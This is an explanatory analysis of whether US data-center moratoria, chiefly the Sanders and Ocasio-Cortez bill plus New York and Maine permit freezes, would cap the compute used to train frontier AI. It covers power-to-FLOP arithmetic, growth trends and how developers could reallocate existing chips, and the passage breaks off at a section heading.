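# Would halting US data-center construction cap the computing power used to train frontier AI?

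## What a construction freeze is meant to limit

A data-center moratorium is a law or order that temporarily stops the building of new data centers. More than 100 local communities in the United States had enacted one by March 2026, and 12 states were considering statewide versions, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The federal bill, from Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress enacts national safeguards. Some of its aims concern electricity prices, jobs and the environment. Another is to slow the development of AI itself, "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

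A construction freeze can slow AI only by limiting the computing power, or compute, that developers put into their most capable models, called frontier models. Data-center buildings are one of several things that determine how much compute a model gets.

### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), with the equipment to power and cool them. The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. One widely used rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, is the source of most public figures on this subject. Fans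 cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. Rows of backup generators, usually diesel, stand beside the buildings, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Analysts look for these outdoor features in satellite images to find AI data centers, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

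The industry measures a data center's size in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) because electric power is the hardest thing to obtain and largely decides where a site can go. Power is also a stable measure, since an operator may replace the chips after a few years but the grid connection and cooling plant stay. Outsiders can estimate it too, as Epoch AI's researchers do by counting the fans on the cooling units. Epoch AI reports that individual sites range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW.

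A site's power can mean either its IT power or its facility power. IT power covers the computers and the network between them. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which make it 20 to 50 percent higher. In Epoch AI's breakdown for a typical Nvidia system, facility power is 2.44 times chip power. The rest of the server multiplies chip power by 1.53, other IT equipment by 1.14, and cooling and losses by 1.4. At that ratio, a site with 100 MW of facility power supplies about 41 MW to its chips.

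Because chips differ in speed, analysts also count capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

### One set of chips, several uses

During training, a model learns patterns from data through an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, called FLOPs. Training a recent frontier model took around 10²⁶ FLOPs, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that this would take about 400 million years if everyone on Earth did one operation per second.

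That figure describes the final training run, which produces the model that the developer releases. The developer first runs experiments, makes failed attempts and trains models that it never releases. In the central estimates that Ostrovsky reports, final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Running a finished model is called inference, whether for paying customers or the developer's own staff.

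The same GPUs can train models and run them for customers. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* recounts that the chips at Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, were first used for training, and that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later contracted to use them. In a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, said it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity at both sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The split between training and other work can also change within a day. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak customer demand, according to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A site's megawatts therefore limit how much training it can do, but its operator decides how much of that capacity goes to training.

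### The training-compute equation

Converting megawatts to training compute takes a few calculations. Dividing a site's IT power by the power needed per installed chip gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by one chip's peak speed gives the site's peak speed in FLOP per second. Equivalently, the site's peak speed is its IT power times the chip's peak speed per watt.

No run reaches the peak. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, a share that Epoch AI and others call utilization. It remains to multiply by the length of the run in seconds, and by the share of the chips that the developer assigns to it:

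**training compute = power available × chip speed per watt × utilization × duration × share of chips assigned to the run**

Each H100 chip needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so 100,000 chips need about 145 MW. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes about 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the group. At 35 percent utilization, that falls to 3.5 × 10¹⁹. A 90-day training run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so a run that used every chip would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

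Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training xAI's Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶. The example is about 13 times the GPT-4 figure and a little over half the Grok 3 figure. It is also conservative, because an H100 works about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers. Most frontier runs now use that format, as far as Epoch AI can tell, and the H100-equivalent is based on the faster speed. At that speed, the same chips would deliver about 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days.

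A construction freeze enters this equation at one place, the power available, and reaches only part of it. Power available at any date is the power of the sites already running plus whatever has come online since. A freeze cuts the additions and leaves the existing sites alone. The developer in the example keeps its 145 MW. If it trains for 180 days instead of 90, it doubles the compute of its run. If it installs chips with twice the speed per watt, it doubles the compute again. A developer with four times as many chips, which had been giving a quarter of them to the run, could quadruple it by assigning the rest. None of these steps requires a new building. (A law that also barred operators from replacing chips in existing buildings would reach chip speed per watt too, but that is a restriction on equipment, over and above a halt to construction.)

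### The baseline: about fivefold growth a year

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's trend page. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same central rate, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth at about fourfold a year over the last decade.

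Fivefold annual growth is the best available baseline, though data for the most recent period are thin. The largest training run with a public estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers have very likely exceeded it since. Epoch AI warns in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. As an indirect check, the same article reports that OpenAI's computing capacity for all purposes grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which is at the low end of the interval.

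If the largest training run stopped growing for a year, it would use a fifth of the compute expected under the baseline trend, and after two years a twenty-fifth. A freeze that halved developers' training compute would set them back by only about five months.

Increased power use accounts for only part of the fivefold annual growth in training compute. In an older analysis of models from 2018 on, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, and the length of runs 1.53-fold. Utilization rose by perhaps a tenth a year, though that estimate rests on few data points. On a logarithmic scale, more chips accounted for about 40 percent of the growth, or 48 percent among the five largest models at any time. More recently, the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled each year, Ostrovsky writes. Dividing the fivefold growth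 by that doubling leaves a factor of about 2.5 a year from everything else.

This is rough arithmetic with trends from different periods, and not all of the 2.5-fold annual growth will last. Part of it comes from training runs getting longer, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and beyond that length a developer does better to start later with newer chips and better methods. If runs stopped lengthening, training compute would still grow about 1.8-fold a year at constant power.

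### What "cap" can mean

In the strictest sense, a cap is an amount of compute that no training run exceeds while the freeze lasts. A construction freeze does not set that limit directly, but existing sites imply a high one. If SpaceX gave all 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 to one 90-day run at 35 percent utilization, the equation yields about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 16 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year from July 2025, frontier runs would not reach that size until the spring of 2027. The case is extreme because SpaceX would have to drop its other uses of the site, but it requires no construction.

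"Cap" can also mean slowing growth without stopping it, which could still be a large effect. Suppose that under a freeze, training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of following the trend of fivefold growth. After two years, the largest run would be about 6 times its starting size instead of 25 times. Developers would reach 25 times about a year and a half later than they would have on the trend.

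Finally, a cap may be meant to limit capability, or what the models can do. Capability is what matters for safety and jobs, but it is the least closely tied to buildings of the three. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, a measure that combines this gain with physical compute, grows about tenfold a year. Developers can also raise capability by using more compute when a model answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without such reasoning.

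A freeze could therefore slow the growth of training compute without capping it, and capability could keep rising even if a freeze did both. Sanders's office speaks of slowing AI development. Refuting that claim would require showing that the largest training run would keep growing at nearly the old rate under a freeze, not just that it would keep growing.

### The argument for a freeze, step by step

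Neither sponsor's announcement explains how fewer buildings would lead to slower AI. The reasoning has to run roughly as follows:

1. Frontier training needs ever more compute.
2. More compute needs new data-center sites in the United States.
3. A freeze stops those sites.
4. No substitute makes up the loss.

If all four hold, a freeze caps the compute that goes into frontier models.

The first premise has the best support. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", and the fivefold trend has lasted for six years. But the trend only shows what developers have done, and they might manage with less computing power if they had to.

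The growing size of the sites supports the second premise. The record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The words "in the United States" are harder to defend because construction could move abroad, although few other countries could take over the whole buildout. Epoch AI projected that American AI data centers would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 2.5 percent of China's generating capacity, but around half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. The sponsors evidently saw this gap, since their bill also bans exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. A second gap is the chips already running in the United States for work other than frontier training.

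Whether a freeze stops the sites depends on its wording and start date. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes a bill that covers expansions of existing data centers as well as new ones. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so most of those due to open within a year or so of a freeze would already be under construction when it began. If the law let builders finish them, its effect on power would be delayed.

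The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, because every factor in the equation other than power is a possible substitute, as are better algorithms and longer reasoning, which the equation leaves out. But the sponsors don't need a premise this strong. If substitutes made up half of the lost growth, a freeze would still slow frontier training. The dispute is then over how much compute each substitute can supply, how soon, and for how many years.

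## What the proposed freezes would and would not stop

Lawmakers use the word "moratorium" for measures that halt quite different things. Some would stop construction at half-finished sites. Others would only stop officials from issuing permits, so developers who already have them could keep building. Because large sites take so long to build, this difference largely determines whether a freeze would limit computing power within months or only after a year or two.

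A stop-work freeze halts new projects, projects already under construction, and upgrades of existing sites. A new-start freeze halts only projects that have not begun construction. A permit freeze halts only new approvals, so a developer that already has its permits can still start building after the freeze begins.

| | Project without permits | Permitted, not begun | Under construction | Upgrade of a running site |
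|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work freeze | Halted | Halted | Halted | Halted |
| New-start freeze | Halted | Halted | Continues | Continues |
| Permit freeze | Halted | Continues | Continues, unless it needs another permit | Continues, unless it needs a permit |

All three proposed freezes would let data centers that are already running keep operating. They differ in which projects they exempt for having been approved or started before the rule took effect.

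### What counts as an AI data center in the federal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the main federal proposal, is a stop-work freeze. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House bill with the same operative wording, H.R. 9442, on June 24.

The bill defines an AI data center as the buildings, equipment and other stationary items, such as server racks, on one site or connected sites under common ownership or control. The site must also meet one of two tests. It qualifies if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". It also qualifies if it has more than 20 MW of capacity or peak load and can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack, circulate liquid to individual components, or submerge them in liquid.

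The use test has no minimum size, and the design test does not mention AI. A large supercomputer for weather forecasting would probably meet the design test, as would a Bitcoin mine of more than 20 MW that keeps its machines in tanks of coolant.

The design test is a reasonable way to identify AI hardware. Its threshold of 20 kilowatts is above what an ordinary rack typically draws and far below what a rack of Nvidia's GPUs draws. The 20 MW floor is low for frontier training. It corresponds to roughly 10,000 to 14,000 H100 chips, depending on whether the figure includes cooling, which the bill does not specify. At 35 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would take about ten weeks to perform the number of operations used to train GPT-4. Building many sites just under 20 MW would not exempt a developer from the bill if each site ran AI models at scale.

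But the bill does not define "at scale". It sets no threshold in chips, FLOP or users, and it does not expressly authorize any agency to set one. A company that trains frontier models in a 500 MW complex clearly qualifies, but a court would probably have to decide whether a university with a few hundred GPUs does. This gap hardly matters for frontier training, since the sites used for it qualify under both tests.

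### "Commence or proceed", and the trouble with "upgrading"

Under the bill's central clause, the "construction or upgrading" of "new or existing" AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" from the day the bill becomes law. The words "or proceed" mean that builders would also have to stop work already under way, even on a site that is 90 percent complete. The bill has no exemption for projects with permits, signed contracts or a half-built shell, although developers would very likely go to court over the money they had already spent.

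The clause also covers the last stage of a project, installing computers in a finished building. The definition of a data center includes its racks, so a hall without them is an unfinished data center, and filling it is construction. The definition also includes gas turbines that the operator owns on its own site, but it appears to exclude a substation or power plant that belongs to a separate utility. Utilities could therefore keep building the power supply for sites that the freeze had stopped, and those sites could open sooner once it ended.

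The bill also leaves "upgrading" undefined, and this is the hardest word to interpret. It could mean enlarging a site with more buildings or power, or it could mean replacing old chips with faster ones, which is one of the main ways to add compute without construction.

The wording favors the broader meaning of "upgrading." The definition includes equipment and server racks, and upgrading a computer ordinarily means giving it better hardware. If "upgrading" meant only adding buildings, it would also be nearly redundant, since "construction" already covers that.

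There is a decent case for the narrower meaning, though. The bill's official title and the section's heading refer only to "new" data centers. Ocasio-Cortez's June announcement describes a ban on expanding existing sites. *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from the office of House cosponsor Terri Sewell, likewise refers to "construction and expansion". The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), is narrower still and applies the halt to the construction or upgrading of "all new AI data center projects". For data centers that companies build or upgrade after the freeze, the bill requires apprenticeship programs, project labor agreements and the consent of the local community, which suit a building project but would be odd conditions for a delivery of servers.

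The bill probably bars wholesale chip replacement, but an operator would have a serious argument that it does not. Replacing a failed chip with another of the same model looks like repair on either reading. New software is not a stationary item, so the bill does not cover it.

### What running sites could still do

The bill does not limit how an operator uses a data center that is already running. It does not cap the size or length of a training run, the share of chips assigned to it, or the electricity a site draws within its existing capacity. SpaceX could lawfully use all of Colossus 2 for a single training run. A developer could also buy or lease another company's data center. If that site already had suitable chips, switching them from other work to AI training would not involve construction or upgrading.

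The bill's reporting rules would not give the government much information about such changes either. They require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, with figures for energy, water, noise, wages and financing. The reports need not include the number of chips or the compute used for training. Energy figures would help outsiders estimate a site's capacity, but not how its operator divides that capacity between training and inference.

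The bill's enforcement provisions are thin. The Secretary may issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but the bill lists no fines. These powers may be enough to stop new buildings, because a large construction site is hard to hide. A ban on chip replacement would be much harder to police, because the work happens indoors and looks like routine maintenance from outside.

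### When the freeze would end

The freeze has no fixed end date. It lasts until Congress passes one or more laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end it. Those laws must require federal review and approval of AI products before release. They must also ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, and include policies to prevent job displacement. Data centers built or upgraded afterwards must not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies, and they must meet the labor and consent rules above.

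Congress has struggled to agree on much smaller AI laws, so a freeze on these terms could last for years. It could also end quickly, because a later Congress could repeal the act without meeting any of the conditions. The act does not specify a duration, so any estimate of its effect on compute has to assume one.

Congress could meet every condition without capping the size of training runs, because none of the conditions concerns training compute. The required review applies to products before release, so a developer could train a model of any size and use it internally without approval.

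### The export ban

The bill's export ban is meant to keep construction from moving abroad. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those on the list, if the hardware is for AI data centers or other large-scale training and deployment. The ban would also cover reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Computing hardware means chips and anything containing them, including networking and storage equipment.

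Probably no country would qualify at first. Many have some AI regulation, but the requirements include preventing job displacement and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. The United States would not meet them when the freeze began.

The combined effect of the ban and the freeze also depends on whether "upgrading" includes replacing chips. If it does, American data centers could not install new AI chips, and most foreign ones could not import them from the United States. If it does not, existing American data centers would become the main lawful market for chips that would otherwise have gone to new sites or abroad, and their operators might replace old chips faster than they do now.

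The ban applies to hardware and not to remote access, so an American developer could still rent computing power in foreign data centers that already have chips. The bill does not specify how it would treat chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a third country. The sponsors' summary describes the ban as covering "US-origin" chips, but that limit does not appear in the bill.

### Permit freezes in New York and Maine

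New York has the first statewide moratorium, and it is much weaker than the federal bill. Executive Order No. 62, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on July 14, 2026, requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside certain discretionary approvals, such as air, water and wetlands permits, for building or expanding data centers of 50 MW or more. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) stresses that this is not a blanket ban on construction. The order does not apply to local permits, so a project that needs only zoning and building approval may go ahead. Projects whose state applications were complete by July 14 may also be exempt. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

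Even the length of the pause is uncertain. The governor's press release gives a limit of one year, but Phillips Lytle (2026), another law firm, points out that the order contains no such limit. The pause lasts until the state completes an environmental study, and the order sets no due date for the study.

The state legislature had wanted something stricter. On June 4 it passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The act would impose a one-year halt on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). As of December 2 it had not yet reached Hochul, and supporters were rallying for her to sign it (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data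 Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

Whether the threshold is 20 or 50 MW matters little for frontier training, because any single site large enough to compete at the frontier exceeds both. A 50 MW site supports about 25,000 H100s if the figure includes cooling, and matching Colossus 2 would take about 60 such sites. Which permits are frozen, and at what stage, has more effect.

New York's order applies to many planned data centers. As of May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, and more than 8 of those gigawatts had entered the queue in 2025 alone, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). But a connection request does not mean a data center will be built, and developers can move many of these plans to other states.

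Maine came close to a broader permit freeze. Its bill, LD 307, would have barred towns and state agencies from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. Maine House Democrats describe the freeze as covering approvals for development, construction and operation, so a developer that already had some permits could still have had to wait for others.

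Governor Janet Mills vetoed LD 307 in April 2026 because it did not exempt a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, which already had a contract and several permits. She would have signed the bill with that exemption, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The state House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the two-thirds required, as Budion (2026) reported in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*. A federal stop-work freeze would likely face demands for similar exemptions from places with half-built sites.

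### Local moratoria and campaign proposals

Sanders gave a figure of more than 100 local moratoria in March 2026. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies to companies, listed at least 63 local actions that month, of which some 54 had passed, according to Truthout's *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers Nationwide*. Fourteen states had considered moratoria by mid-2026, and seven of those efforts had failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pallone Backs National Moratorium on AI Data Centers*.

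These are counts of places, so they are a poor measure of computing power. A county moratorium could block a gigawatt project, or nothing at all if no one planned to build there. Developers can also move, which is the AI Now Institute's main argument for acting nationally. The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, gives the example of a project that went across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes a time-bound halt to the "approval and construction" of new data centers to give states and towns time to write their own rules. It also proposes that federal law leave those governments free to be stricter.

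AI Now cites the Sanders bill as a strong example, but AI Now's own proposal differs from it. The bill has no time limit and covers existing sites, while AI Now's wording refers only to new data centers and leaves unclear what happens to those under construction. The campaign group Food & Water Watch asks for a moratorium on "new data centers" until regulations are in place, which leaves the same question open. Both groups' proposals could be read as freezing only new construction starts. The Sanders bill would also do only that if its sponsors deleted the words "or proceed" and removed its coverage of upgrades, an obvious compromise if they need votes from districts with projects under way.

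### What the sponsors want, and where the bills stand

The bill's findings are mostly about AI itself. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", and technology executives on job losses. They also cite the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The bill would instead stop data-center construction, which is a much less direct way to limit training.

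The two sponsors have also presented the bill differently. In March, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office warned of a threat to "the future of humanity", listed slowing AI as an aim, and argued that the export ban would stop a global race to build dangerous systems. When Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office announced the House version in June, it kept the demand for safe AI but did not mention slowing development, and it referred to "long-term economic and social stability".

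Other supporters care mainly about electricity. Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wants a national moratorium until data centers no longer harm "air, water, and power bills", according to his office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In November, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for one. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guarantees that electricity rates will not rise, according to a Washington Examiner story on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. A freeze on those terms could end as soon as developers paid for their own power plants, in which case it would do little to slow AI.

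Neither federal bill has moved since it was referred to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026), which lists 15 sponsors for the House version, all Democrats. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats gathered outside the Capitol to urge Congress to pass the bill, as reported in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Unless the outgoing Congress passes it by early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

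The new majority may not want a freeze this strict. E&E News' *Pallone plots data center crackdown* reports that Pallone, whose committee would handle the bill, plans to pursue "federal guardrails" first and hold a moratorium in reserve as a threat. NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming* reported that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not said before the election whether he would push for one. President Trump, who has pushed to expand data centers, could veto any bill that passed, and an override would take two-thirds of both chambers. As of early December 2026, the stop-work freeze exists only as a bill, and the one statewide freeze in force is New York's pause on permits.

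## How much compute frontier training uses and how much more it could take over

The proposed freezes would not affect chips that are already running, so a developer that wanted a larger training run could take chips from its other work or rent them from another company. There seems to be a lot of room to do this, because even the largest training runs probably use only one or two percent of the world's AI chips while they last. But many of the other chips are doing work that their users would be reluctant to give up.

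### From the world's stock to five developers

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Nobody counts the chips directly, so *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports to estimate sales of each chip model from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

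Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning revenue from delivered hardware, and by late 2025 it took only weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale well before a cloud company receives the chips. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the lag between sale and use was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

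The location of AI chips is harder to establish than their sales. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of about 500 large AI computing clusters found that the United States had about three-quarters of their combined performance and China had 15 percent, but the survey covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. If the US share of world capacity was also three-quarters at the end of 2025, about 12 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running were in the United States.

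The newest estimates for individual developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which appeared in September 2026 but covers December 2025. The estimates include all the chips a developer uses for research, training or inference, whether it owns or rents them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
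| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's total, minus cloud customers and other internal uses |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's total, minus ranking of ads and posts |
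| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Capacity of the Colossus sites in Memphis |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million chips, or 38 percent of the 16 million running. If only 12 million were running, the five had about half. Epoch AI's summary that they had "less than half" is probably right, but it depends on how long the chips took to install.

The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmest. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to chips by assuming that each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling that year. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and market rental prices, gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling. If it did, OpenAI had only a little over a million H100-equivalents.

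Anthropic's figure is less certain because it depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on compute that year. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the gap, or the memo could be wrong. Google's and Meta's total capacities are known, but it is hard to work out how they are divided. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, but outsiders have to guess how much of the rest DeepMind gets.

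Roughly 10 million H100-equivalents were therefore running outside the five frontier developers, where they ranked social-media posts, ran open models, served smaller AI companies and trained systems for video, biology and robotics. The frontier developers' compute was already growing faster than the rest before anyone proposed a freeze. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. If a freeze held the world's compute constant, the same increase in share would still quadruple theirs.

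No comparable count exists yet for the end of 2026. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow about threefold again during the year, and cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts. With more efficient chips, each company would then have about four times its 2025 computing power. OpenAI's total would be around 7 million H100-equivalents.

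### Research, inference and the final run

Developers do not publish how they divide their chips, so the evidence comes from spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, and its spending was split roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, though the inference figure is derived from a reported profit margin.

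More recent figures from Anthropic's IPO filing show that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The research share fell at OpenAI as its products grew but probably rose at Anthropic, whose revenue was growing even faster, so growth in sales does not automatically reduce the share of compute used for training.

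Final training runs make up a small part of AI companies' spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai.

Each of these percentages has an uncertain numerator or denominator, and for OpenAI both are uncertain. The denominator, OpenAI's total spending on training and research compute, comes from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, the total would be $7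 billion and the share spent on final training runs would fall to about 7 percent.

The cost of OpenAI's final training runs is also an estimate. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, Epoch AI based its estimate on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values give around $400 million, most of the roughly $500 million total for the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in the period.

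The totals for the two Chinese companies are reliable because the companies reported them when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting the FLOP for each released model into chip-hours and then dollars. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about 12 percent, close to the other two, though this is somewhat too low because the total still includes Hailuo research. "Around a tenth" is a fair reading of all three shares, but none of the figures cover 2026.

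These spending shares don't imply that a developer could make its largest run ten times bigger by dropping its experiments. One reason is that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

Timing matters more, because a final run lasts only a few months and its share of annual spending understates the share of chips it uses in those months. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, so it probably had around 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when GPT-4.5 was training. Epoch AI's range for the size of the training cluster implies that this one run used between a fifth and a half of the fleet. A run that already uses a third of the fleet could at most triple its computing power by taking over the rest.

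### What OpenAI's whole fleet could do in 90 days

Suppose that OpenAI had stopped all its other work at the end of 2025 and put its 1.7 million H100-equivalents on a single 90-day run, at 35 percent utilization and in 16-bit arithmetic:

**1.7 × 10⁶ chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP**

That is about nine times the compute used to train Grok 4. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the result to 9.2 × 10²⁷. Both results assume that OpenAI could combine its many sites for one training run.

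Developers have not disclosed how much compute they used to train their newer models, but outside estimates put the largest runs of early 2026 near 10²⁷ FLOP. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos range from about 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The upper figure assumes 300 megawatts of chips, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, running for three months in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization.

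OpenAI's whole fleet could do a training run 4.6 times as large as one of 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 9 times as large in 8-bit. The 8-bit figure is more consistent with the estimates for recent runs, which also assume that format. At fivefold growth a year, a ninefold increase equals about 16 months of growth, and a 4.6-fold increase about 11.

The ratio between the largest run and the whole fleet is partly an assumption, however. Analysts arrived at 300 megawatts by assuming that a developer with one or two gigawatts would give a certain share of it to its largest run, and nobody outside the companies has measured that share. If Anthropic gave Mythos twice as many chips as estimated, the possible gain from reallocation would be half as large.

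The larger fleets of late 2026 would raise the absolute numbers without changing this ratio much. Four times as many chips could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic, but normal runs on that fleet would also be larger. The gain is limited by the share of the fleet that a run already uses, and a developer that goes from using a fifth of its chips to using all of them cannot repeat that increase.

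### Colossus 1 and the market for running chips

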